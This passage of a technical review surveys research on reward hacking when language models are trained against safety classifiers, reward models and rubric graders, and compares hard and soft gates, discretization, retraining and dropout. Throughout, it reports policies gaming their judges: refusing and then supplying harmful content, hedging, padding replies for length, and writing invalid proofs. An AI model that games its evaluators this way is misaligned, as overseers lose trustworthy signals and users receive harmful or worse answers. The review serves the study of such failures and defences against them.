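The researchers also trained Llama with WildGuard's probability as the reward, and of the paper's results, these most resemble the feared failure of a soft gate. Measured with gpt-oss-120b, passed harm rose significantly in one run, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent of answers to harmful prompts. The rise in the other run, from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent, was not significant. Measured with Qwen3Guard, passed harm showed no clear change in either run.

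Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. An opening refusal is a superficial feature of safe text, like the warnings in the earlier example about cleaning chemicals, and it apparently raised WildGuard's score without removing the harm. The share of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 9.7 to 66.0 per cent in the run with the significant increase. (WildGuard's confidence cutoff was 0.99, so its figures are not directly comparable with Jev's.)

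Harmful answers still became rarer overall in that run, falling from about 9.8 to 3.0 per cent under gpt-oss-120b's labels, as calculated by dividing the amount of missed harm by its share of all harm. Training removed much of the harm WildGuard caught, while the harm it missed roughly doubled. This shows that a policy can exploit a graded safety score, but the researchers had no binary WildGuard run, so it is unknown whether a hard gate would have prevented the exploitation or made it worse.

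Only one of two standard safety tests gave a warning about training with WildGuard. On HarmBench, a set of 300 requests for harmful behaviour, the attack success rate fell from 28.7 per cent for the original Llama to 4.0 and 6.3 per cent after training. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the average harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. Judged by HarmBench alone, the binary Jev reward would also have looked successful, since attack success fell to 16.3 and 16.7 per cent. The probability reward gave 4.0 and 15.3 per cent, but the second of those runs had been at 1.3 per cent 100 steps earlier, so results from a single checkpoint are weak evidence for comparing the two rewards.

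### What people thought of the confident misses

All the figures above depend on labels from language models, and people disagreed with many of those labels. Two annotators examined 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Among 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had called unsafe or controversial, the final human label was harmful for only 13.3 per cent, and for the 18 that Qwen3Guard had called unsafe, it was harmful for 11.1 per cent. Qwen3Guard therefore overstated the rate of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

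The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they never both labelled a confident miss as harmful. If a label from either annotator is enough, the share of harmful answers among the 60 rises to 33.3 per cent. Many of these cases seem to be borderline ones, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

A judge that exaggerates equally at the start and end of training can still show the direction of a trend correctly. But the audit included no answers from the binary runs or from early training, so people have not confirmed that real harm increased under the binary reward or decreased under the probability reward. Of ten confidently passed answers that the final human label marked harmful, two stronger automatic judges, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5, each caught one.

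The binary result is also concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts. Passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on these prompts, but by only 1.1 and 1.2 points on all other harmful prompts, which was not significant. The researchers looked for this split only after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant rise on health prompts. A policy that gives slightly too much detail about medication may be exploiting the judge, or it may be giving answers that reasonable people would accept.

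The study used only two seeds per reward and tested the binary reward on only one model, so it can show that a soft reward sometimes does better than a hard one, but not how often. It also tested only the two ends of a range of possible curves, leaving out steep sigmoids around a threshold, rewards capped below the maximum score, and rewards with three or five levels. It therefore does not show which kind of soft gate a designer should choose.

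### The cost in refusals and helpfulness

A policy can lower both the share and the amount of passed harm by refusing more, so safety evaluations also need to measure over-caution. *Jev-as-a-Reward* measured this with OR-Bench-Hard, which contains 1,319 prompts that sound dangerous but are not.

| Policy and reward | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard (%) | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|
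| Llama, original | 28.7 | 50 by definition |
| Llama, probability | 25.6 and 15.7 | 22.7 and 34.1 |
| Llama, binary | 9.0 and 24.0 | 27.5 and 33.9 |
| Llama, probability with helpfulness term | 42.8 and 22.9 | 59.4 and 53.2 |
| Qwen, original | 17.9 | 50 by definition |
| Qwen, probability | 47.8 and 76.9 | 16.8 and 19.7 |
| Qwen, probability with helpfulness term | 70.2 and 26.6 | 44.1 and 46.5 |

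Llama's safety gains under the probability reward did not come from more refusals of this kind, but Qwen's refusals rose sharply. Both models also became less helpful on ordinary instructions, measured by how often gpt-oss-120b preferred their answers to the original model's. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283 in the two probability runs. Helpfulness fell by almost the same amount under the binary reward, so the shape of the safety reward probably did not cause the loss.

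Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts removed most of that loss. On Llama, it also lowered HarmBench attack success to 1.7 and 3.3 per cent, below the rates with the probability alone. The reward for harmful prompts did not include the added score, and a refusal still earned nearly the full reward. None of these runs therefore tested a gate in which a helpful answer competes with a safe one, as in the products of helpfulness and safety described earlier.

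### Discretizing a reward model's scores

Viswanathan and colleagues claim that many differences between reward scores are meaningless, and they tested this claim in training. To turn a reward model's continuous scores into a few levels, they ran the model four times on each answer, randomly disabling a small part of the network each time, and measured how much the score varied. They used this variation to group answers whose true scores were probably close together, then used each group's rank as the reward. Answers with the same rank get the same reward, so group normalization has no difference between them to enlarge.

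In a controlled experiment, the researchers built reward models with a known flaw. They collected pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, only one answer followed the instructions. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These flawed pairs made up 10 per cent of one training set and 20 per cent of another. A policy could raise its reward by following instructions, as intended, or by hedging.

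When 20 per cent of the pairs were flawed, policies trained on the raw scores got better at the task and then worse, and they used more hedging words as training went on. One of them answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar". The policy trained on discretized rewards settled on a plain answer to the same riddle. Discretizing therefore limited the exploitation, but the policy still hedged somewhat more than before. When 10 per cent of the pairs were flawed, raw scores still hurt performance, but the hedging was less obvious.

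Clipping the most extreme scores worked well when 10 per cent of the pairs were flawed but very badly when 20 per cent were. The discretized reward, which removes small differences between scores, worked in both settings. This somewhat supports the idea that the small differences do harm. But the researchers had made hedging easy to learn and had built it into the reward consistently, so the experiment shows what discretizing can do when a flaw is known to exist.

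In a second experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instructions, mathematics and ordinary chat requests. They measured performance on three benchmarks with checkable answers, at two strengths of the KL penalty. Discretizing the reward scores improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. One of the clearer cases used a reward model called GRM and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Training lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 47.2 per cent to 39.5 per cent with raw scores but only to 45.9 per cent with discretized ones, so the benefit of discretizing in this case was mainly that it prevented damage.

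"No significant loss" is a lenient standard when each setting has only three runs. With the reward model Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent after discretizing. In one run, the trained model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which made the variation between runs so large that the drop did not count as significant. The same failure occurred with raw scores elsewhere, so discretizing may not have caused it.

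These experiments favour a few levels over a continuous score, but they do not support cutting every score at one point. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, the researchers compared their method with a cut at the median score. The cut ranked a good answer above a bad one only about two thirds of the time, while the raw scores did so 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The cut had higher specificity, but its average across the two measures was still below that of the raw scores for all four reward models. The median is a poor threshold when most answers in a group are good or most are bad, so a safety gate with a fixed, meaningful threshold should lose less from such a cut.

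### Pass/fail rewards for emotional conversation

The closest direct comparison between a sigmoid and a hard cut comes from a chat model for emotional companionship. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter reward model, WorldPM, on pairs of more and less empathetic replies. They used it to reward a policy for beating a fixed reference reply. One version used WorldPM's probability that the policy's reply was better as the reward, and the other used a discrete verdict on which was better.

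The continuous version resembles Preference as Reward but uses a stronger reply as the reference. Its reward is also capped at 1, yet the policy still exploited it. WorldPM had learned to score long replies higher because the better replies in its training data were usually longer, so the policy's replies grew until they reached the maximum length.

The discrete reward delayed this exploitation. The paper shows the delay only as a curve, without stating when exploitation began in each run or how many runs it compared. It does give figures for a separate comparison, which measured the effect of adding a reference reply. Exploitation began after about 3,000 samples when the reward was WorldPM's unscaled score, and after about 4,000 when the reward was relative to the reference reply.

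Zhang and colleagues suggest that a verdict is a clearer signal than a probability and harder to exploit. Once a reply has won, raising its probability from 0.90 to 0.95 earns nothing more, so a policy has less reason to keep adding words. The errors here also differed from those in the comparison with Jev, which may matter. Jev's confident misses were scattered cases near a disputed boundary, whereas WorldPM had a smooth preference for length that rewarded every extra sentence. When a flaw is graded like this, a graded reward lets a policy earn more by exploiting it a little further each time.

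The same project also used a pass/fail reward, which the policy exploited. To make the policy sound less like a machine, the team trained a judge to decide whether a person or a model had written a reply, and gave a reward of 1 when the verdict was "human". A version of the judge that saw only the reply was right 90.8 per cent of the time on test data. During reinforcement learning with this version, the policy learned to sound natural at the expense of logic, and the team called the reward hacking severe. A version that also saw the conversation was slightly less accurate, at 89.5 per cent, but more robust in training. WorldPM chose the better reply 98.0 per cent of the time on its test set, more often than the team's own empathy judge, but the policy exploited it within a few steps.

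### A soft gate that paid for wrong answers

A hard gate also did best in the comparison of correctness gates described earlier, by Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*. The share of wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more, which the paper calls the reward-hacking rate, was 0 per cent with the hard gate, 18.7 per cent with the soft one and 34.2 per cent with none. With $q$ as the reasoning score, from 1 to 5, the hard-gated reward was:

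$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ q/4) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earned a reward between 0.7 and 1. The softer version also gave wrong answers some reward, though the paper does not give its formula. The version without a gate added the correctness and reasoning scores together.

Most of the problems asked for a proof, so a policy could copy the claim from the question, surround it with invalid steps and still look competent. This may have been easier to learn because Tu and colleagues sampled only two answers per problem in training. If both answers are wrong, a hard gate gives both zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. But if a soft gate gives one a slightly higher reward, group normalization turns the rewards into advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, the same as for a correct answer and a wrong one.

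This leak differs from the pursuit of excess scores because it rewards answers below the threshold. For example, a narrowly failing answer keeps part of its helpfulness reward. A steeper curve would reduce the leak. So would a curve that gives zero reward to every failing answer and rises only above the threshold, but that curve would also reward a policy for scoring higher.

The test set had only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead in accuracy over the other two versions came to just two or three problems. Its hacking rate of zero may mean that wrong answers with good-looking steps earned no reward, not that the policy stopped writing them. The judge, the language model o3-mini, was instructed never to give a wrong answer more than 3 for its reasoning. If every correct answer had scored the maximum of 5 and no wrong answer had reached 3, the average reasoning score over all test answers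 could have been at most 3.37. The hard gate's average was 3.89, so some wrong answers must have scored at least 3.

The same language model also checked whether each proof was correct by comparing it with a human solution. A policy could in principle fool this check too, and the hacking rate would miss those cases because it counts only answers that the judge marked wrong. In a small audit, the judge's verdicts matched those of two of the paper's authors on 19 of 20 randomly chosen answers, which suggests that grading errors were not common.

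Both *H²R* and *Echo-N1* also found graded scores useful when combined with a hard condition, so that a high graded score could not make up for failing the condition. When Zhang and colleagues trained their empathy judge, they multiplied a pass/fail result by a graded score for its reasoning. With the pass/fail result alone, the judge's reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out examples declined, but with the combined reward the judge kept improving.

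### What each study varied

The direction of the result changes with the scorer and with what the graded part of the reward measured.

| Study | Scorer | What the researchers varied | Result | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jev-as-a-Reward* | Jev, a safety judge | Probability or a cut at 0.5 | Confidently passed harm fell with the probability and rose with the cut | Towards the graded reward |
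| *Jev-as-a-Reward* | WildGuard, a safety classifier | The classifier, with a graded reward throughout | One reference judge saw passed harm rise | A graded safety reward can fail, but no hard version for comparison |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Reward models with a planted taste for hedging | Raw scores or a few levels | Less hedging and better task performance with levels | Towards discrete levels |
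| Viswanathan and colleagues | Four existing reward models | Raw scores or a few levels | Better in 10 comparisons, undecided in 14 | Towards discrete levels |
| Zhang and colleagues | WorldPM, a reward model for empathy | Probability or a discrete verdict | Exploitation began later with the verdict | Towards the hard reward |
| Tu and colleagues | A correctness check and a reasoning score | Hard gate, soft gate or none | Highest accuracy with the hard gate | Against paying for failed answers |

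## How to tell whether the hacking has moved, and what protects the classifier

The experiments that compared soft and hard rewards used scorers with different weaknesses, so their results do not show whether any particular gating classifier will stay reliable. Developers have to measure its reliability during training, using a reference judge that never supplies reward. The warning sign is a classifier score that keeps rising above the threshold $\tau$ while the reference judge's verdicts on the same answers stop improving or get worse.

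In an invented example, developers sample 1,000 answers to the same sensitive prompts at steps 100 and 300 of a training run. They record how far passing answers exceed the threshold on average, how many answers pass, how many the reference judge labels harmful, and what share of those harmful answers the classifier passes with high confidence. The table shows three results they might find at step 300.

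| Checkpoint | Mean excess score | Pass rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Share of harm passed confidently (%) | Confident misses per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Step 300, improvement | 2.5 | 96 | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Step 300, concentration | 2.5 | 96 | 3 | 60 | 18 |
| Step 300, relocation | 2.5 | 96 | 8 | 75 | 60 |

The classifier's mean excess score and pass rate are the same in all three cases, so neither can be used to distinguish them. With improvement, harm falls and the classifier misses the same share of it as before. With concentration, harm falls by the same amount, but the classifier misses most of what remains. With relocation, the number of confident misses triples, but the harm rate still falls from 10 to 8 per cent, so someone who measured only the harm rate would not see the increase.

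Suppose the classifier is confident about 500 of the passing answers at step 100 and about 800 at step 300. The harm rate among these answers is 4 per cent at step 100. By step 300 it falls to 0.75 per cent with improvement or 2.25 per cent with concentration, but rises to 7.5 per cent with relocation. Very high scores therefore become less trustworthy only with relocation.

Small samples and judge errors can obscure these patterns. A count of 20 varies by about 4.5 through chance, so 1,000 answers are enough to detect a rise to 60 but not a fall to 18. A reference judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers would report about eight confident misses among 800 confidently passed answers even if there were none, so people need to read a sample of the flagged answers.

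The relocation pattern shows that a policy is exploiting the classifier, but not that the soft gate caused it. To test whether it did, the developers need a second run with a hard gate and the same starting model, prompts and classifier. If confident misses triple in both runs, the shape of the gate made little difference.

### Measuring what training has just added

A harm rate includes faults that the policy had before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead measures only recent changes. In that study, a grading model rewarded answers for each criterion they met on a list, or rubric. Every 25 steps, a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers to 300 medical and 300 science test prompts.

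Let $N_k$ be 1 if the grader credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and let $w_k$ be its weight. The exploitation rate is then

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

If the grader newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 10 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

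With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. The training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together. The exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on science questions, with no upward trend. Policies two and four times as large showed about the same rise under the weaker grader on medical questions.

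A grader that makes random mistakes also gives some new credits wrongly, so a rate above zero does not show that the policy is learning to exploit the grader. The rise in that rate under the weak grader is better evidence, although each configuration had only one training run. For a safety gate, developers could count how many of the policy's answers that have just gone from failing to passing are labeled harmful by the reference judge.

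Yang and colleagues look at whether two judges' scores diverge during training rather than at the size of the gap, because a judge with a constant bias can still show the direction of a trend. In their main medical run, the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell. They concede that a judge whose errors change with the policy could also produce this divergence.

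Regular checks by a panel are expensive, so the rubric study also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers $o$ to each prompt $x$, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric $C$:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \bigl[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

with both log-probabilities averaged per token. A value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in front of it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. Under the weak grader that peak came midway through training, when the training reward was still rising. A developer could put a written safety policy in place of the rubric, but the study did not test this.

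### A flat top just above the threshold

The simplest defence is to cap the gate a little above $\tau$, so that an answer that has passed comfortably gains nothing from a higher score. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, tested something similar on a video generator trained against a learned reward model. One version pushed every generated video towards a fixed score of 0.9. The generator never reached it, so the push never stopped. The other version used a hinge,

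$$\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{real}} - \ell_{\text{generated}})$$

where $\ell$ is the reward model's raw score. The push stopped once a generated video scored as high as a real one for the same prompt, which happened on 44 per cent of steps.

The generator tended to exploit the reward by making videos nearly static. Before this training, 49 of 72 test videos showed clear motion. Afterward, 41 did with the fixed target and 50 did with the hinge. Each figure comes from a single run. Su and colleagues also retrained the reward model throughout both runs, so the result does not show what a flat top would do for a classifier that is not retrained.

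To decide where to set the cap, developers can plot the reference judge's harm rate against the classifier's score. If the harm rate falls from 12 per cent just above the threshold to 5 per cent one unit higher, and is still 5 per cent at two units, they have little reason to reward scores beyond the first unit. They need to repeat the check as training changes the answers. A cap removes a useful incentive if higher scores do reflect greater safety, and it doesn't prevent a trick that can raise the score to the cap.

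### A stronger classifier

A classifier with fewer errors gives the policy less to exploit under any gate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how well a judge's accuracy protects it from hacking. Two small Qwen2.5 policies solved school mathematics problems, and language models judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The reward was a sigmoid of the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No", so it was soft and bounded, and training used no KL penalty.

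Wang measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a judge gives a random correct solution a higher score than a random wrong one. The depth of hacking was

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. A depth of 0 means no change, and a depth of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong solution. The table gives results for the smaller policy and five of the judges.

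| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted before training (%) | Accepted in steps 101–150 (%) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9 | 99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26.5 | 86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16.1 | 47 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28.2 | 76 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 26.8 | 89 | 0.85 |

More accurate judges tended to resist exploitation better. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. But even the best judge accepted almost half of the wrong solutions by the end of training. No combination raised accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain.

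Hacking might instead depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, but one planned comparison counts against this. The smaller policy with the 3B judge had a wider gap in ability than the larger policy with the 7B judge, yet it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations, with two to four runs each, are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

Wang's judges were not specially trained for the task, but most gating classifiers are. Fine-tuning improved the verifier that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics, but also made it vulnerable to exploitation that the original verifier had resisted during training. A high AUC on ordinary outputs is therefore useful evidence that a classifier will resist exploitation, but does not guarantee it.

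Stronger judges also cost more. Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost 20 times as much per input token as their training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

Even a perfect judge can favour worse answers if the rules it applies are incomplete. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, the rubric study's panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without it. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9 per cent rewarded correctness or leaving something out. A safety policy that rewards warnings but does not penalise padding would have the same weakness.

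*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward to fill this gap. It split each answer into sentences and defined precision as the share that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the share of the rubric that the answer covers, so a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. On medical questions, the trained policy beat the original in 68.0 per cent of comparisons, up from 10.6 per cent when the reward used coverage alone. This reward would penalise unnecessary warnings, but a language model decides what is necessary, and its decisions agreed only moderately with those of stronger graders. The policy might also learn to exploit those decisions.

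### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

As the policy changes, developers can label its new outputs and retrain the classifier on them. Robotics researchers used a version of this idea well before it reached chat models. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) gave a classifier examples of a completed task and rewarded a simulated robot for reaching states that it classified as successful. After each round, they retrained the classifier with the robot's latest states as negative examples. According to *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, VICE counters a policy's tendency to find states that fool a fixed classifier.

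The method helped on all three tasks that Fu and colleagues tried. A four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With a fixed classifier it ended 2.71 metres short on average, and with retraining 0.64. The final distance to the goal also fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for an arm pushing an object, and from 0.35 to 0.20 for a point in a maze, though the maze results varied widely between runs. VICE also changed how the reward entered the learning problem, so retraining may not explain the whole gain.

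Retraining makes the reward depend on what the policy has recently done. If good examples and policy outputs are equally common in the training data, the best possible classifier gives an output $x$ the score

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)}$$

Suppose one kind of output makes up 2 per cent of the good examples but 8 per cent of the policy's outputs. The classifier gives it a score of 0.2, so the policy learns to produce less of it. If its share falls to 2 per cent, the score rises to 0.5. *SERL* compares the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. Training settles if the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the good examples, because every output then scores 0.5 and changing the outputs wouldn't raise the policy's score. But training isn't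 guaranteed to reach that point. The policy can move to a new error after each correction, and may return to an old one if the retraining data no longer cover it.

Safety classifiers have a further problem with labels. VICE labels everything the robot does as a failure, even its successes. A safety classifier retrained this way would learn to reject good answers because they resemble the policy's writing. Someone therefore has to label the new answers correctly, which takes time or money. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) extended VICE with active queries, which ask a person to label selected outcomes. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites evidence from another system showing that the signals a model generates for itself are not enough without outside human preference data.

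A retrained classifier can also become too good at telling goal states from the robot's current states. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) observes that telling them apart is easier than reaching the goal, so the classifier gives almost every attempt a low score and the robot has little to learn from. The researchers therefore consider it critical to regularise the classifier, which means limiting how sharply it can separate the two groups. Without such limits, retraining could bring back the lack of signal that soft gates are meant to fix.

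There is little evidence that the contest between the generator and the reward model settles. With a fixed reward model, the video generator in *CoRe* raised its average reward from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with clear motion fell from 68 to 28 per cent. With retraining alone, the share rose to 84–90 per cent, then fell to 17–19 per cent. It stayed above 80 per cent only when Su and colleagues combined retraining with the hinge and with extra terms that kept the generator close to real videos. They also showed the reward model real videos of poor quality, so that it would learn quality and not just realism. However, the stable version trained the generator for only about 100 steps from the shared starting point, too few to show that it would have stayed stable.

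A result from chat models is more encouraging but also limited. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy that wrote up to four replies in each simulated conversation with a patient. With the paper's method, scores on MindEval, a separate test, stayed high throughout training. Without it, the policy exploited the same patterns as when it wrote single replies. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can also settle on a better-hidden form of reward hacking. Stable scores from a retrained classifier would not reveal this, so the reference judge should stay outside the retraining. Developers also need to reset $\tau$ after each round, since the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

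### Several classifiers and their shared errors

A gate can use several classifiers and take the lowest score, so that a harmful answer has to pass all of them. Averaging the scores can let one classifier's mistakenly high score outweigh another's low score. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.45 average 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.7 even though 0.45 does not.

How much this helps depends on how many errors the classifiers share. Llama-Guard-3 missed half of the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, so requiring approval from both would only have halved those misses. Training would then favour the harmful answers that both classifiers miss.

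Wang's experiments suggest that stronger judges may share more of their errors. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges did so more often, with a measured depth between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers that seemed to have fooled the 7B judge were correct. The rubric study found a similar overlap. Its weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as its strong one, but both graders made each type of error in nearly the same proportions.

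Extra classifiers also use more compute and raise more false alarms. If two classifiers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe answers, a gate that requires both to approve rejects between 5 and 10 per cent of them. That could push the policy towards needless refusals.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only at steps that include that criterion. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so group normalization still compares them fairly. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

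The argument for it rests on variance. Let $c_k$ be what criterion $k$ adds to an answer's lead over the group average, before normalization. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being absent, then

$$\text{mean lead} = (1-f)\sum_k c_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

Two answers can both have a full lead of 1, with one getting all of it from a single criterion and the other getting 0.1 from each of ten. At $f = 0.5$ both have a mean lead of 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.025 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

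With Qwen3-8B, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical ones. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were left out. Leaving out 60 per cent did slightly worse than leaving out none.

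Dropout is weaker when several criteria reward the same thing. If three near-duplicates are each dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Dropout is better suited to a reward that averages many criteria than to a gate that requires every safety rule to hold. An answer that breaks exactly one rule would pass such a gate whenever that rule was dropped, which happens half the time at $f = 0.5$. Developers could always keep the essential safety rules and apply dropout only to the quality criteria.

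### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training, or return to an earlier checkpoint, when the reference judge's scores start to fall. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs with Qwen3-8B, the best score was 31.2 per cent without dropout and 31.5 per cent with half the criteria left out, so choosing the best checkpoint would have worked nearly as well as dropout. The difference was larger on science questions, where the best score was 67.5 per cent without dropout and 69.8 per cent with it.

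Stopping at the first sign of exploitation may be too early. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the accuracy of the sampled training answers peaked after the depth of hacking had reached 0.3. However, much of the later gain in accuracy seems to have come from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently rather than solving more problems.

Early stopping needs frequent reference judgments and ends any useful learning still under way. Choosing among many checkpoints by one judge's scores favours checkpoints that the judge overrates, so developers should confirm the final choice with prompts and a judge that were not used to select it.
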